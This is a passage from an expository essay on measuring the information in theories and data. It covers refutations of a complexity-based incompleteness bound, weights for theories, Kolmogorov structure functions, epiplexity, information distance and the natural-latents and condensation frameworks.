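where |x| is the length of x. In n + 1 = 1 + n, a complicated n adds to both terms, so δ stays below a fixed bound. They prove that for every sound theory that includes arithmetic there is a number N such that no theorem has δ greater than N, and they conclude that any sentence above N is unprovable.

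But no sentence x has δ(x) above N. Grenet (2010), in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, corrects a detail of the definition and writes out a step that Calude and Jürgensen had only sketched. A program can read a formula x, followed by an end marker such as "++" that never occurs in a grammatical formula, and print x. This takes |x| bits plus a constant, so δ(x) is at most that constant. As Grenet remarks, the argument works for all grammatical formulas, not only theorems. The bound therefore also holds for false and unprovable sentences, so it rules out none of them.

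The same problem affects a result that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff cite in Chaitin's defence, that the probability of a true sentence being provable goes to zero as sentences get longer. Calude and Jürgensen derive it by showing that strings with δ below N make up a vanishing share of all strings of a given length. Those strings include every grammatical sentence, so the calculation shows only that long strings of symbols are rarely grammatical.

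Salehi also refutes the measure by supposing that sentences above the bound exist. Let S be a sentence whose δ exceeds the bound by more than a few bits. The sentence "contradiction implies S" is a tautology, since a contradiction implies everything, so every theory proves it. But it is only a few symbols longer than S, and a program that prints it needs only a small change to print S. Its δ is therefore at most a few bits lower than that of S, which still puts it above the bound. Calude and Jürgensen's theorem would then imply that no theory can prove this tautology, which contradicts the fact that every theory does.

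A simpler example shows that δ isn't even the same for logically equivalent sentences. Joining a thousand copies of "0 = 0" with "and" gives a sentence equivalent to a single "0 = 0". The longer sentence has thousands of symbols, but a very short program prints it, so its δ is thousands of bits lower.

Calude and Jürgensen write that using their bound to measure the power of a theory "makes no sense", because the bound depends on how one encodes the sentences as strings.

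### What a satisfactory weight would look like

After these failures, Salehi asks which weights could work at all. He requires separation as well as order. Separation, which he calls the equivalence principle, means that two theories have the same weight only if each proves the other. This mutual provability is logical equivalence, the strictest of several notions of equivalence in use. Invariance follows from order, as it does with Carnap and Bar-Hillel, so it needs no separate condition.

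Requiring a theory to weigh at least as much as anything it implies rules out most bit counts. A contradiction implies everything, and everything implies a tautology, so every theory's weight must lie between the weight of a tautology and the weight of a contradiction. If weights are whole numbers, only finitely many values are possible.

However, there are infinitely many theories to fit in. Let A and B be any two theories with finitely many axioms that include Robinson arithmetic, with B strictly stronger than A. By a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some sentence ρ is neither provable nor refutable from A together with the denial of B. Take the theory "B, or else both A and ρ". It is strictly weaker than B, because A and ρ can hold without B, and strictly stronger than A, because A can hold while B and ρ both fail. Repeating the step gives infinitely many theories between A and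 B, no two of them equivalent. Some of these must share a weight, so no whole-number weight for theories of arithmetic can satisfy both order and separation.

This also rules out measuring each theory by the length of its shortest equivalent set of axioms. That length is by definition the same for equivalent theories. But only finitely many sets of axioms are shorter than any given length, so some theories need very long ones. The contradiction "0 = 1" implies all of these theories and is only three symbols long.

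With real numbers, both demands can hold together. List all the sentences of the language as ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, … and let the weight of a theory T be

V(T) = the sum of 2^(−n) over all n such that T proves ψₙ.

In binary, the nth digit after the point is 1 if T proves the nth sentence and 0 if it doesn't. A stronger theory has a 1 wherever a weaker one does, so its weight is at least as large. And if two theories have the same weight, they have the same digits and hence the same theorems. (Some numbers have two binary expansions, as 0.1000… equals 0.0111…, but one of the two always ends in zeros. That can't happen here, because every theory proves the infinitely many tautologies on the list.)

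No program can compute such a weight for theories in ordinary first-order logic, even those with finitely many axioms. A sentence S is a logical truth exactly when "not S" is equivalent to a contradiction, which under order and separation happens exactly when "not S" weighs the same as a contradiction. A program that computed both weights could therefore decide whether any given sentence is a logical truth, and Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. For simpler logics that do have such an algorithm, like the propositional logic of "and", "or" and "not", V is computable for finite theories.

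A weight is easier to define if it doesn't have to satisfy separation. Salehi describes one that uses a fixed collection of finite structures, each of a different size, and counts how many make a theory false. This weight satisfies order, and a program can compute it. It closely resembles Carnap and Bar-Hillel's count of the states that a sentence rules out.

Mathematicians regularly use an even cruder weight, which picks one structure and gives a theory the weight 0 if it is true there and 1 if it is false. For example, invertible matrices satisfy the axioms of group theory, but multiplying them in a different order can give a different result. The axioms weigh 0 and the commutative law weighs 1, so the axioms don't imply the law. Salehi knows of no unprovability result obtained from a weight that satisfies both order and separation.

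### Four sentences

We can work out V by hand for a language with a single basic sentence p. Up to equivalence, the language has four sentences: p, not-p, a tautology and a contradiction. If we list them in this order, they contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The theory with the axiom p proves p and the tautology, so it weighs 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625.

| Theory | What it proves | Weight | Weight with not-p listed first |
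|---|---|---|---|
| p | p, tautology | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| not-p | not-p, tautology | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Tautology | tautology | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Contradiction | all four | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

Both lists satisfy all three demands, but p is heavier than not-p under one and lighter under the other. Neither p nor not-p implies the other, so order requires only that both weigh at least as much as the tautology and at most as much as the contradiction. Separation requires their weights to differ but doesn't determine which is larger, so that depends on the order of the list. Salehi shows that we have the same freedom with any list of theories. We can go through the list one theory at a time and give each new theory any number above those of the weaker theories already numbered and below those of the stronger ones.

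Even a more sophisticated way of weighing theories could not ensure that a heavier theory always implies a lighter one. Of any two different real numbers, one is larger, but in many pairs of theories, such as p and not-p, neither implies the other.

Salehi also shows that T implies U exactly when T has a 1 in every place where U has one, so comparing the digits one by one does show whether one theory implies another. In the original list, p has the digits 1010 and not-p has 0110. Each has a 1 that the other lacks, so neither implies the other, and the first two places show which sentences they disagree about. The weights 0.625 and 0.375 contain the same digits, but interpreting those digits requires the list of sentences. The 0.25 gap between the weights comes only from the difference in value between the first and second places on the list.

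## Can structure be counted apart from noise?

Scientific theories, unlike the axioms of arithmetic, have to account for data, and data usually contain noise. Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of what can be learned from such data because it counts noise as information. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (Chedid, 2017) compares 1,000 characters of *War and Peace* with 1,000 characters picked at random. Only the Tolstoy passage can be compressed, so by this measure the random characters contain more information. The physicist Peter Grassberger concluded that Kolmogorov complexity is closer to our idea of randomness than of complexity.

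### The shortest model that leaves only noise

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate the two. To describe a string x, first specify a finite set S that contains x, and then give the position of x in a list of the members of S. The set takes K(S) bits and the position takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The Kolmogorov structure function

h_x(α) = the smallest log₂|S| among all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

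gives the number of bits still needed for the position when the description of the set can use at most α bits.

The table is for the run of 1,000 tosses with 900 heads, assuming the run has no other regularity. It treats the number 1,000 as known and leaves out small constants.

| Set | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs of 1,000 tosses | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
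| Runs with exactly 900 heads | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| The same, with the first 100 tosses spelled out | 57 | 418 | 475 |
| This run only | 474 | 0 | 474 |

The last three totals are all about equal to K(x), so no description of x is noticeably shorter. A set whose total is about K(x) is called *optimal* for x. The minimal sufficient statistic is the shortest program for the simplest optimal set, which here is "exactly 900 heads". The third set only moves 47 bits of noise from the position into the model. The structure function falls from 1,000 to 464 over the first 10 bits, and after that each extra bit used to describe the set shortens the position by only one bit.

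MDL minimises the total, so it hardly distinguishes among the last three sets. For this reason, Grünwald and Vitányi describe the minimal sufficient statistic as a refinement of an idealised MDL. The statistic depends on the order of the heads and tails as well as the number of heads. A run of 900 heads followed by 100 tails also belongs to the second set, but describing it takes far fewer bits than specifying its position in that set, so the set misses most of its structure.

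Several other measures have a similar aim. Moshe Koppel's *sophistication* (1988) uses programs instead of sets. It is the length of the shortest program p that prints x from some input d, where p and d together are at most a few bits longer than K(x). The program must halt on every input, because otherwise a short general-purpose interpreter could serve as p for every string. *Effective complexity*, from Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd, is the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. Charles Bennett's *logical depth* measures time instead of bits, as the number of steps a nearly shortest program takes to print the string.

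### Are scientific laws compressions of data?

Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the split between structure and noise with observations of heavenly bodies. They treat the laws of gravity and their parameter values as the meaningful part of a compressed description of the data, and the measurement errors as the accidental part.

In *Algorithmic Randomness in Empirical Data* (2003), the philosopher James McAllister rejected the view that scientific laws are compressions of data. He argued that real data sets are incompressible because every data point depends partly on perturbations that follow no pattern. He thought a law instead picks out a pattern that the data exhibit with a certain amount of noise.

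Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in *Empirical Data Sets Are Algorithmically Compressible* (2005) with theoretical arguments and examples of compressible data. They worked with minimum message length, a close relative of MDL that takes the best explanation to be the theory that compresses the data most.

Data can be partly random and still compressible. Every toss of the biased coin is random, but the whole run can be described in 474 bits instead of 1,000. Suppose, similarly, that an astronomer records 1,000 positions of a planet to 20 binary digits each, and errors affect only the last 6 digits. A law that predicts the other 14 reduces the record from 20,000 bits to 6,000, plus the length of the law. McAllister is right that the law alone doesn't reproduce the data and that the errors don't compress, but the data as a whole would be incompressible only if the errors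 randomized all 20 digits. His own account of laws as patterns with noise fits the two-part description well, because the set gives the pattern and the data's position in the set gives the noise.

### Counting the states of a process

Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of physics, measures the structure of a random process rather than that of a single string. It groups all pasts that give the same probabilities for what comes next. Each group is a *causal state*, and an ideal predictor needs to remember only which state the process is in. The *statistical complexity* of the process is the entropy of its causal states, or the average number of bits needed to record the current one.

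| Process | Causal states | Statistical complexity | New randomness per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Strict alternation, 0101… | 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Golden-mean process | 2 | 0.918 bits | 0.667 bits |

A fair coin has a single causal state because past flips don't affect future ones. In the alternating sequence, the last symbol determines the next, and the two states are equally common. The golden-mean process never produces two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 it is always 1. The process spends two thirds of its time in the state "the last symbol was 1" and one third in the other state, and the entropy of that split is 0.918 bits.

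By these measures, the fair coin has no structure, which is correct. But the calculation assumes we know the probabilities and ignores how long it takes to work out the current state.

### What a large statistic contains

All the amounts of structure so far have been tiny, and chance rarely produces larger ones. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) shows that a string sampled from a distribution P almost always looks random relative to P. So if P has a short description, the string has a short model that leaves only noise unexplained. Strings with a large minimal sufficient statistic do exist, though, and for some the statistic is essentially the whole string (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, *Algorithmic Statistics*, 2001).

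The large statistics of two unrelated strings can contain the same information, namely which programs halt. Suppose a computer runs all programs of up to k bits side by side and lists each new string they print. Let N be the number of strings the list eventually contains. If N is 13, which is 1101 in binary, we can cut the list into blocks of 8, 4 and 1. Someone who knows that the first two of these four digits are 11 can wait for the first 12 strings and pick out the block of 4. Specifying a string's position in this block takes 2 more bits. In general, the digits for the block and the digits for the position add up to about k, so the block is an optimal set for any string in it whose complexity is about k.

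Vereshchagin and Shen call such sets standard descriptions. Up to terms that grow like the logarithm of the string's length, no other sets do better. But the strings in a block may share nothing except when they appeared on the list. The digits of N are information about halting, because once N strings have appeared, we know that no program still running will print a new one.

*On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) shows that slightly relaxing the definition of sufficiency gives a minimal statistic equivalent to an initial segment of the halting sequence, whose digits record which programs halt. Two unrelated strings can share the same segment. Without the relaxation, the minimal statistic can also contain noise, which it was supposed to leave out.

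These results are of little use for a 10-bit statistic like "900 heads", because they ignore terms about that large. Leonid Levin doubted that the strings they do apply to matter in practice, because he did not believe that strings with much information about halting "could exist in the world". Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, point out that a string can have such information without having a large statistic. They describe a string of about n random-looking bits that contains about n bits of information about halting, although its minimal sufficient statistic is close to zero bits.

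Another response is to restrict the models. A set S is a *strong* model of x if a short program computes S from x and halts on every other input too. "Exactly 900 heads" is a strong model, because a program can count the heads in any string. The obvious program for finding a string's block doesn't halt on every input, because it waits for the string to appear on the list, and some strings never do. The restriction brings the theory closer to what statisticians mean by a model, but some strings, which Vereshchagin and Shen call strange, have no strong models as good as their best unrestricted ones.

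### Epiplexity

A different approach limits the time available for finding and using a model. With unlimited time, a chess program that learned by playing against itself contains almost no information, because the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short and together determine the program. Sophistication also has a practical problem, because Chaitin's incompleteness theorem implies that no formal theory can prove that a particular string has a sophistication above some fixed limit.

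Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure for observers with limited computing time. Let X be a random data set of n bits and T(n) a time limit. The candidate models are programs P that can, within T(n) steps, both calculate the probability of any given data set and generate a random one. Let P* be the candidate that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over X. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest. Then

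S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the *epiplexity* of the data, and H_T is their *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is L(M) in a two-part code whose model must run within a time limit.

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast algorithm can tell apart from coin tosses. The output's Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores computing time, is at most about k. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output's entropy is nearly n and its epiplexity is nearly constant, so the output is almost all noise to an observer who can't find the seed.

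Proving that any data have high epiplexity is harder. Finzi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n, which grows very slowly. The evidence for larger values is experimental.

### Estimating epiplexity from training curves

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the candidate programs. Their simpler estimate is the regret of a prequential code, which Yang and colleagues also use for L(M). A training curve plots the loss, which is the number of bits the network uses to encode each new item, and the regret is the area between this curve and the final loss. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for simple data, because it falls at once. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

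This estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be an upper bound. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use *requential coding*, in which a teacher network learns from the real data and a student network learns from samples that the teacher generates. The sender has to specify each sample to a receiver who already has the current student. This takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, which measures how far the student's fall short. Adding up these bits over all training steps gives an explicit code length for the finished student.

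Requential coding is usually 2 to 10 times slower than the simpler estimate, which tends to be several times larger, although the two mostly rank data sets in the same order. With either method, training a network with N parameters on D tokens (characters, pixels or other small units) and then encoding a data set of d tokens takes about 6ND + 2Nd arithmetic operations. Finzi and colleagues look for the network with the shortest total code within a given compute budget. They tried only a limited range of networks, so a shorter program may exist.

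In one experiment, the data came from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later, with a data set of 100 million tokens. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, they quickly learned to predict perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so entropy was maximal and there was almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly and epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short, so the length of the program that generates the data doesn't determine how much there is to learn from the data.

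In another experiment, a network had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. To predict the result well, the network has to infer the hidden cells from the part of the result it has already seen, although the program that generated the data never does this. As more cells were hidden, epiplexity rose and the computation needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially.

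Finzi and colleagues also compared English web text, chess games and small images, using 5 billion tokens of each and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. Images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was noise, such as exact pixel values. When the researchers extrapolated to a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations, language still had the most epiplexity and images the least, but this result relies on published formulas for how loss falls with scale and on the less rigorous estimate.

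### The same data for different observers

Epiplexity depends on the time limit and usually increases with it. With typical values in those formulas, ten times the computation raises epiplexity by about 55% when computation is scarce. But more computation can also lower it, as it did in a longer test with rule 54. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, and others wrote out 15 intermediate rows first. With small budgets, predicting directly worked better, and the networks had to learn increasingly complicated shortcuts. Above a certain budget, writing out the intermediate rows worked better, and epiplexity fell abruptly. These networks had probably learned the short rule and applied it over and over.

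Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated price histories can fall sharply once the observer receives the simulator's code.

Epiplexity depends even on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. Both versions contain the same facts, since the moves determine the position. With enough computation, putting the position first gave higher epiplexity, because the network then has to work out how the game could have reached that position. Epiplexity therefore fails the demand of invariance, at least if we apply that demand to data, because two records with the same content can differ in epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues want epiplexity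 to depend on order, because they are measuring what a learner can extract from the data.

### Equal amounts of different structure

None of these measures satisfies separation either. The minimal sufficient statistics "900 heads" and "100 heads" each take about 10 bits. A process that never produces two 1s in a row has the same statistical complexity, 0.918 bits, as the golden-mean process, which never produces two 0s in a row.

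Two processes can have the same statistical complexity but differ in how random they are. Take a sequence in which every second symbol is 0 and the others are fair coin tosses. Its two causal states, "a 0 comes next" and "a toss comes next", are equally common, so its statistical complexity is 1 bit. A strictly alternating sequence of 0s and 1s also has a statistical complexity of 1 bit, but it is completely predictable, while the sequence with coin tosses produces an average of half a bit of new randomness per symbol.

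The same is true of epiplexity, because it is the length of a program, and many different programs have the same length. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". They trained the networks from the chess experiment further on two new tasks. The networks that had seen the position first, and so had the higher epiplexity, were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good as the others at solving chess puzzles. Nobody could have predicted from the number of bits alone which task the extra structure would help with.

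## When do two descriptions say the same thing?

Different theories can have the same value on any of the measures so far, because each measure is applied to one theory or data set at a time. We can instead measure the distance between two descriptions directly. A useful distance would be zero for two wordings of the same theory and large for theories that disagree. To test a proposed distance, we need a criterion for when two theories count as the same. Logicians and philosophers have several.

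### From shared theorems to shared definitions

Salehi's weights use the strictest criterion, logical equivalence, which requires two theories to have the same theorems. Theories with different vocabularies can't meet it, even if they differ only in notation. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, give the example of linear orders, such as the order of the whole numbers. The theory of these orders can use either "less than" (<) or "at most" (≤). Neither version's axioms contain the other's symbol, but the two versions clearly differ only in notation.

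Definitional equivalence, which Clark Glymour brought into the philosophy of science in the 1970s, allows for this. Each theory must be able to define the other's symbols, and once we add the definitions, both theories must have the same theorems. The two theories of order have these axioms:

- With <: nothing is less than itself; if x < y and y < z, then x < z; and of any two different things, one is less than the other.
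- With ≤: if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y; if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z; and for any x and y, either x ≤ y or y ≤ x.

We add to the first theory the definition "x ≤ y means that x < y or x = y", and to the second "x < y means that x ≤ y and x ≠ y". Each theory can now prove the other's axioms. For example, suppose x ≤ y and y ≤ x, but x and y are different. Then x < y and y < x by the definition of ≤, so x < x, which contradicts the axioms for <. So x and y must be the same, as the first axiom for ≤ requires.

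The definitions also have to fit together. Defining x < y to mean that x ≤ y is false gives a relation that obeys all the axioms for < but reverses the order. If we combine this definition with the definition of ≤ above, x < y implies x ≤ y, which implies that x < y is false.

Definitional equivalence can't hold between theories about different kinds of objects. For example, Tarski formulated Euclidean geometry with only points, Hilbert used points and lines, and Schwabhäuser and Szczerba used only lines. Barrett and Halvorson's *Morita equivalence* also allows definitions of new kinds of objects. We can form ordered pairs, merge two kinds into one, select the objects that meet a condition, or treat some objects as the same. To get lines from points, we can take all pairs of different points and treat two pairs as the same if all four points lie on one line. Barrett and Halvorson prove that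 such definitions never lead to new theorems in the old vocabulary. They reject a looser criterion, categorical equivalence, because it counts some theories as equivalent that we have good reason to distinguish.

A measure can be invariant under one of these criteria but not another. For example, the length of the shortest set of axioms is the same for logically equivalent theories, but it can differ between the theory of order written with < and the one written with ≤.

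### Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics

Physicists rarely state their theories as formal axioms. According to *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018), applying these criteria to theories that have no formulation in first-order logic remains an open problem. One well-known dispute is whether the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are equivalent.

The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics predict the same motion for a mass m on a spring with stiffness k. The Lagrangian formulation describes the mass by its displacement x from the resting position and its velocity v. It uses the function L = ½mv² − ½kx² and the rule that the rate of change of ∂L/∂v equals ∂L/∂x. For the spring, this gives mass times acceleration equal to −kx. The Hamiltonian formulation replaces the velocity with the momentum p and uses the function H = p²/2m + ½kx². Its rules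 are that x changes at the rate ∂H/∂p, which is p/m, and p changes at the rate −∂H/∂x, which is −kx. To translate from the Lagrangian version, we set p = ∂L/∂v and H = pv − L. This works whenever the equation for p has a unique solution for v, which is not true of every Lagrangian.

Textbooks usually treat these as two formulations of one theory. The philosopher Jill North argued in 2009 that they are different theories, because the space of positions and momenta has less mathematical structure than the space of positions and velocities. She takes that structure to be part of a theory's description of the world. Thomas Barrett later argued that the answer depends on which mathematical structures we count as part of each formulation. Everyone in this debate agrees on how the spring moves, but they disagree about which parts of the mathematics describe the world, and comparing the equations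 can't settle that disagreement.

Formal criteria can also classify theories as equivalent when they are about different things. Suppose an English theory has the single axiom "all ravens are black" and a French one has the single axiom "tous les cygnes sont blancs" ("all swans are white"). If we define "cygne" as "raven" and "blanc" as "black", the two theories are definitionally equivalent. These definitions mistranslate the French words, but the criterion doesn't depend on what the words mean. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) raises a similar problem for dual theories, which are physical theories with an exact formal correspondence. Two such theories can be logically equivalent and still disagree once we interpret their terms, so even logical equivalence can be too weak a criterion.

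### Information distance

Algorithmic information theory compares two descriptions without using theorems or definitions. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010; results first announced in 1993) defines the distance between two strings as the length of the shortest program that can convert either string into the other.

Such a program can be much shorter than two separate one-way programs. Suppose x and y are unrelated random strings of n bits. Converting x into y takes about n bits, and so does converting y into x. But a single string of n bits that marks the places where x and y differ is enough for both. Flipping the marked bits turns x into y, and flipping them again turns y back into x. Bennett and colleagues prove that a similar overlap is always possible, so the distance is

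E(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)},

up to a term that grows like the logarithm of the distance. *Information Distance Revisited* (2018) shows that equality holds if the distance is at least logarithmic.

Bennett and colleagues argue that E is a "universal cognitive distance". Up to a constant, it is the smallest of a large class of distances that an algorithm can approximate from above and that don't put too many strings close to any one string. If any distance in this class puts two strings close together, E does too.

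As a result, E puts a theory very close to its negation. A short program can add "it is not the case that" to the front of a theory T or remove it again, so the distance between T and not-T is only the few bits this program needs, even if T takes a million bits to write down.

E can also be very large between equivalent theories. Let r be a typical number with a million binary digits, and add the tautology r = r to T. The padded theory has the same theorems as T. A short program can remove the padding, but a program that adds it must contain r, which takes about a million bits. E depends on the longer of these two programs, so T is about a million bits from the padded theory but only a few bits from a theory that contradicts it.

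If we try to avoid the effect of padding by taking the smallest distance between any rewording of T and any rewording of another theory U, all theories become close to each other. T can be reworded as "T, and either U or not-U", and U as "U, and either T or not-T". A short program converts one rewording into the other by swapping T and U.

### Comparing files with a compressor

E is uncomputable, but an ordinary compressor can stand in for K. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi (2005), in *Clustering by Compression*, define the normalised compression distance as

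NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

where C(x) is the compressed size of the file x and xy is the two files joined together. Suppose two files compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,500 bytes together. Their distance is (1,500 − 1,000)/1,200, or about 0.42. Identical files have a distance near 0, and files with nothing in common have a distance near 1. Dividing by the larger size is important because a difference of 9,000 bases is large for two genomes of 18,000 bases but tiny for two genomes of three billion.

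The method uses only file sizes and needs no knowledge of the subject. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used it to reconstruct the accepted family tree of 24 species from their mitochondrial DNA. They also sorted 36 pieces of music into pop, jazz and classical with only six errors.

But files can be similar in ways that have little to do with content. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi also clustered works by Russian authors, first in Russian and then in English translation. The English clusters partly followed the translators instead of the authors, because the wording of the translations obscured some of what the originals contributed. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi warn that the distance reflects the dominant feature two files share, which may not be the one we have in mind.

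A better compressor doesn't solve this problem. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) states that better compression should give better results, because the measure then comes closer to its uncomputable ideal. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi point out that this isn't guaranteed, because better compression may shrink some terms of the formula more than others. The ideal also has the same problems with negation and padding as E. Suppose a theory compresses to 1,000 bytes, its negation to 1,005, and the two together to 1,010. Their distance is 10/1,005, or about 0.01. If we pad the theory with a tautology that adds 9,000 incompressible bytes, the padded version and the original together take about 10,000 bytes. Their distance is 9,000/10,000, or 0.9, although the two are equivalent.

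Under both distances, any program that converts one text into another counts as a translation. Normally we also expect a translation to preserve what the text asserts, and a program that adds "not" doesn't do that. So we have to decide which conversions preserve meaning before we can measure the length of a translation in bits. For the ravens and the swans, deciding this requires knowing what the words refer to.

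### Natural latents

We can use shared observations to determine what the terms of two models refer to. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different *latent variables*, which are quantities that a model uses but nobody observes directly. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

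They divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and state two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it from any sufficiently large region of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one region gives us almost no information about the state of a distant one.

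If Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. The exact case has a short proof. By redundancy, we can calculate the value of Alice's variable from X₁ or from X₂, and the two results always agree. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of Bob's variable, so the two results are too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they never vary, so for each value of Bob's variable, Alice's has exactly one value. If both variables are natural, each is a function of the other.

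Alice can get this guarantee only if her variable satisfies the redundancy condition. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's variable has to be a function of whichever he chooses, so it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This correspondence avoids the problem with negation. Suppose Alice's variable records whether a coin favours heads, and Bob's records whether it favours tails. Each variable is a function of the other, but the shared tosses show that Alice's "favours heads" corresponds to Bob's "does not favour tails", so nobody can mistake a claim for its opposite.

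The theorem tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two results usually match, unless the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so by the theorem it determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits. Carol's result doesn't determine the bias, because "mostly heads" is compatible with a bias of 0.6 or 0.9.

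The conditions are demanding. Alice and Bob must divide the observations in the same way and assign them the same probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover agents who make different predictions. Bob's latent variable must account for everything that links X₁ and X₂. A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity that we can calculate from either part alone accounts for all the dependence between the two. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate. They argue informally that gases, biased dice and some random processes qualify, but they don't test the conditions on real data. They cite how easily children learn words, and similarities between trained networks, as evidence that concepts converge in practice. We would expect such convergence if natural latents were common, but it doesn't show that they are.

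### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable for all the observations, but most subjects need many concepts, each relevant to only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* (2025) is a theory of how to organise these concepts as latent variables. Each variable has a *scope*, the set of observations it helps to explain. The variables whose scope includes an observation must together be enough to reconstruct it.

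The score measures how much we have to read to answer a question about some of the observations. We have to read every latent variable whose scope includes at least one of them. Each variable adds its entropy to the score, minus any information already contained in variables with a larger scope that includes its own. The total can't be less than the entropy of those observations. A model is a *perfect condensation* if it reaches this minimum for every set of observations.

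*Elementary condensation*, a 2026 post by Kirchner, gives an example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The first row of the table gives the entropy of the words, and the others give the number of bits we have to read under different ways of organising the same information. The last row isn't in Kirchner's post.

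| Organisation | Any one word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (entropy) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic stored once for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic stored for words 2 and 3, word 1 stored separately | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Everything in one variable for all three words | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the model that stores the topic once for all three words is perfect. The model in the last row has the same total length, so we can't distinguish the two by description length alone, but with that model we have to read all 4 bits to learn a single word. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, contrasts the theory with Shannon's, which is about encoding information when all of it must be encoded.

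*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, by Gillen and Chiang, explains when a perfect condensation is possible. Each observation in a variable's scope must by itself determine that variable, as the word "cat" determines the topic. The variables must also satisfy certain independence conditions, so that variables with larger scopes account for all the dependence between them.

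Eisenstat's correspondence theorem applies to any two perfect condensations of the same observations. For a given scope, each model has a collection made up of the variable with that scope and all the variables whose scopes contain it. Each model's collection is then a function of the other's. The individual variables need not match. In the example, one model's variable for word 1 might record only which of the topic's two words came up, while another's records the whole word. Both variables take 1 bit to encode once we know the topic, so both models are perfect. The first variable determines the second only when combined with the topic.

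Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this one, in which a single variable covers all the observations. Eisenstat has a more general theorem for models with imperfect scores. It limits how much information about a concept in one model can be missing from the corresponding part of the other. The limit is weaker when information has leaked into neighbouring variables or when the independence conditions don't quite hold.

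It isn't clear how often real data allow a good enough condensation. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes an example in which each observation is the sum of rolls of several biased dice, and the biases are the latent variables. He would like examples that are "a bit less artificial". Images may not fit the strongest version of his conditions, because details such as a tree's branches can be too close in scale to the whole tree. Two models of a random walk can divide it at different points, and he expects each variable in one model to correspond to a small group of variables in the other rather than to a single variable.

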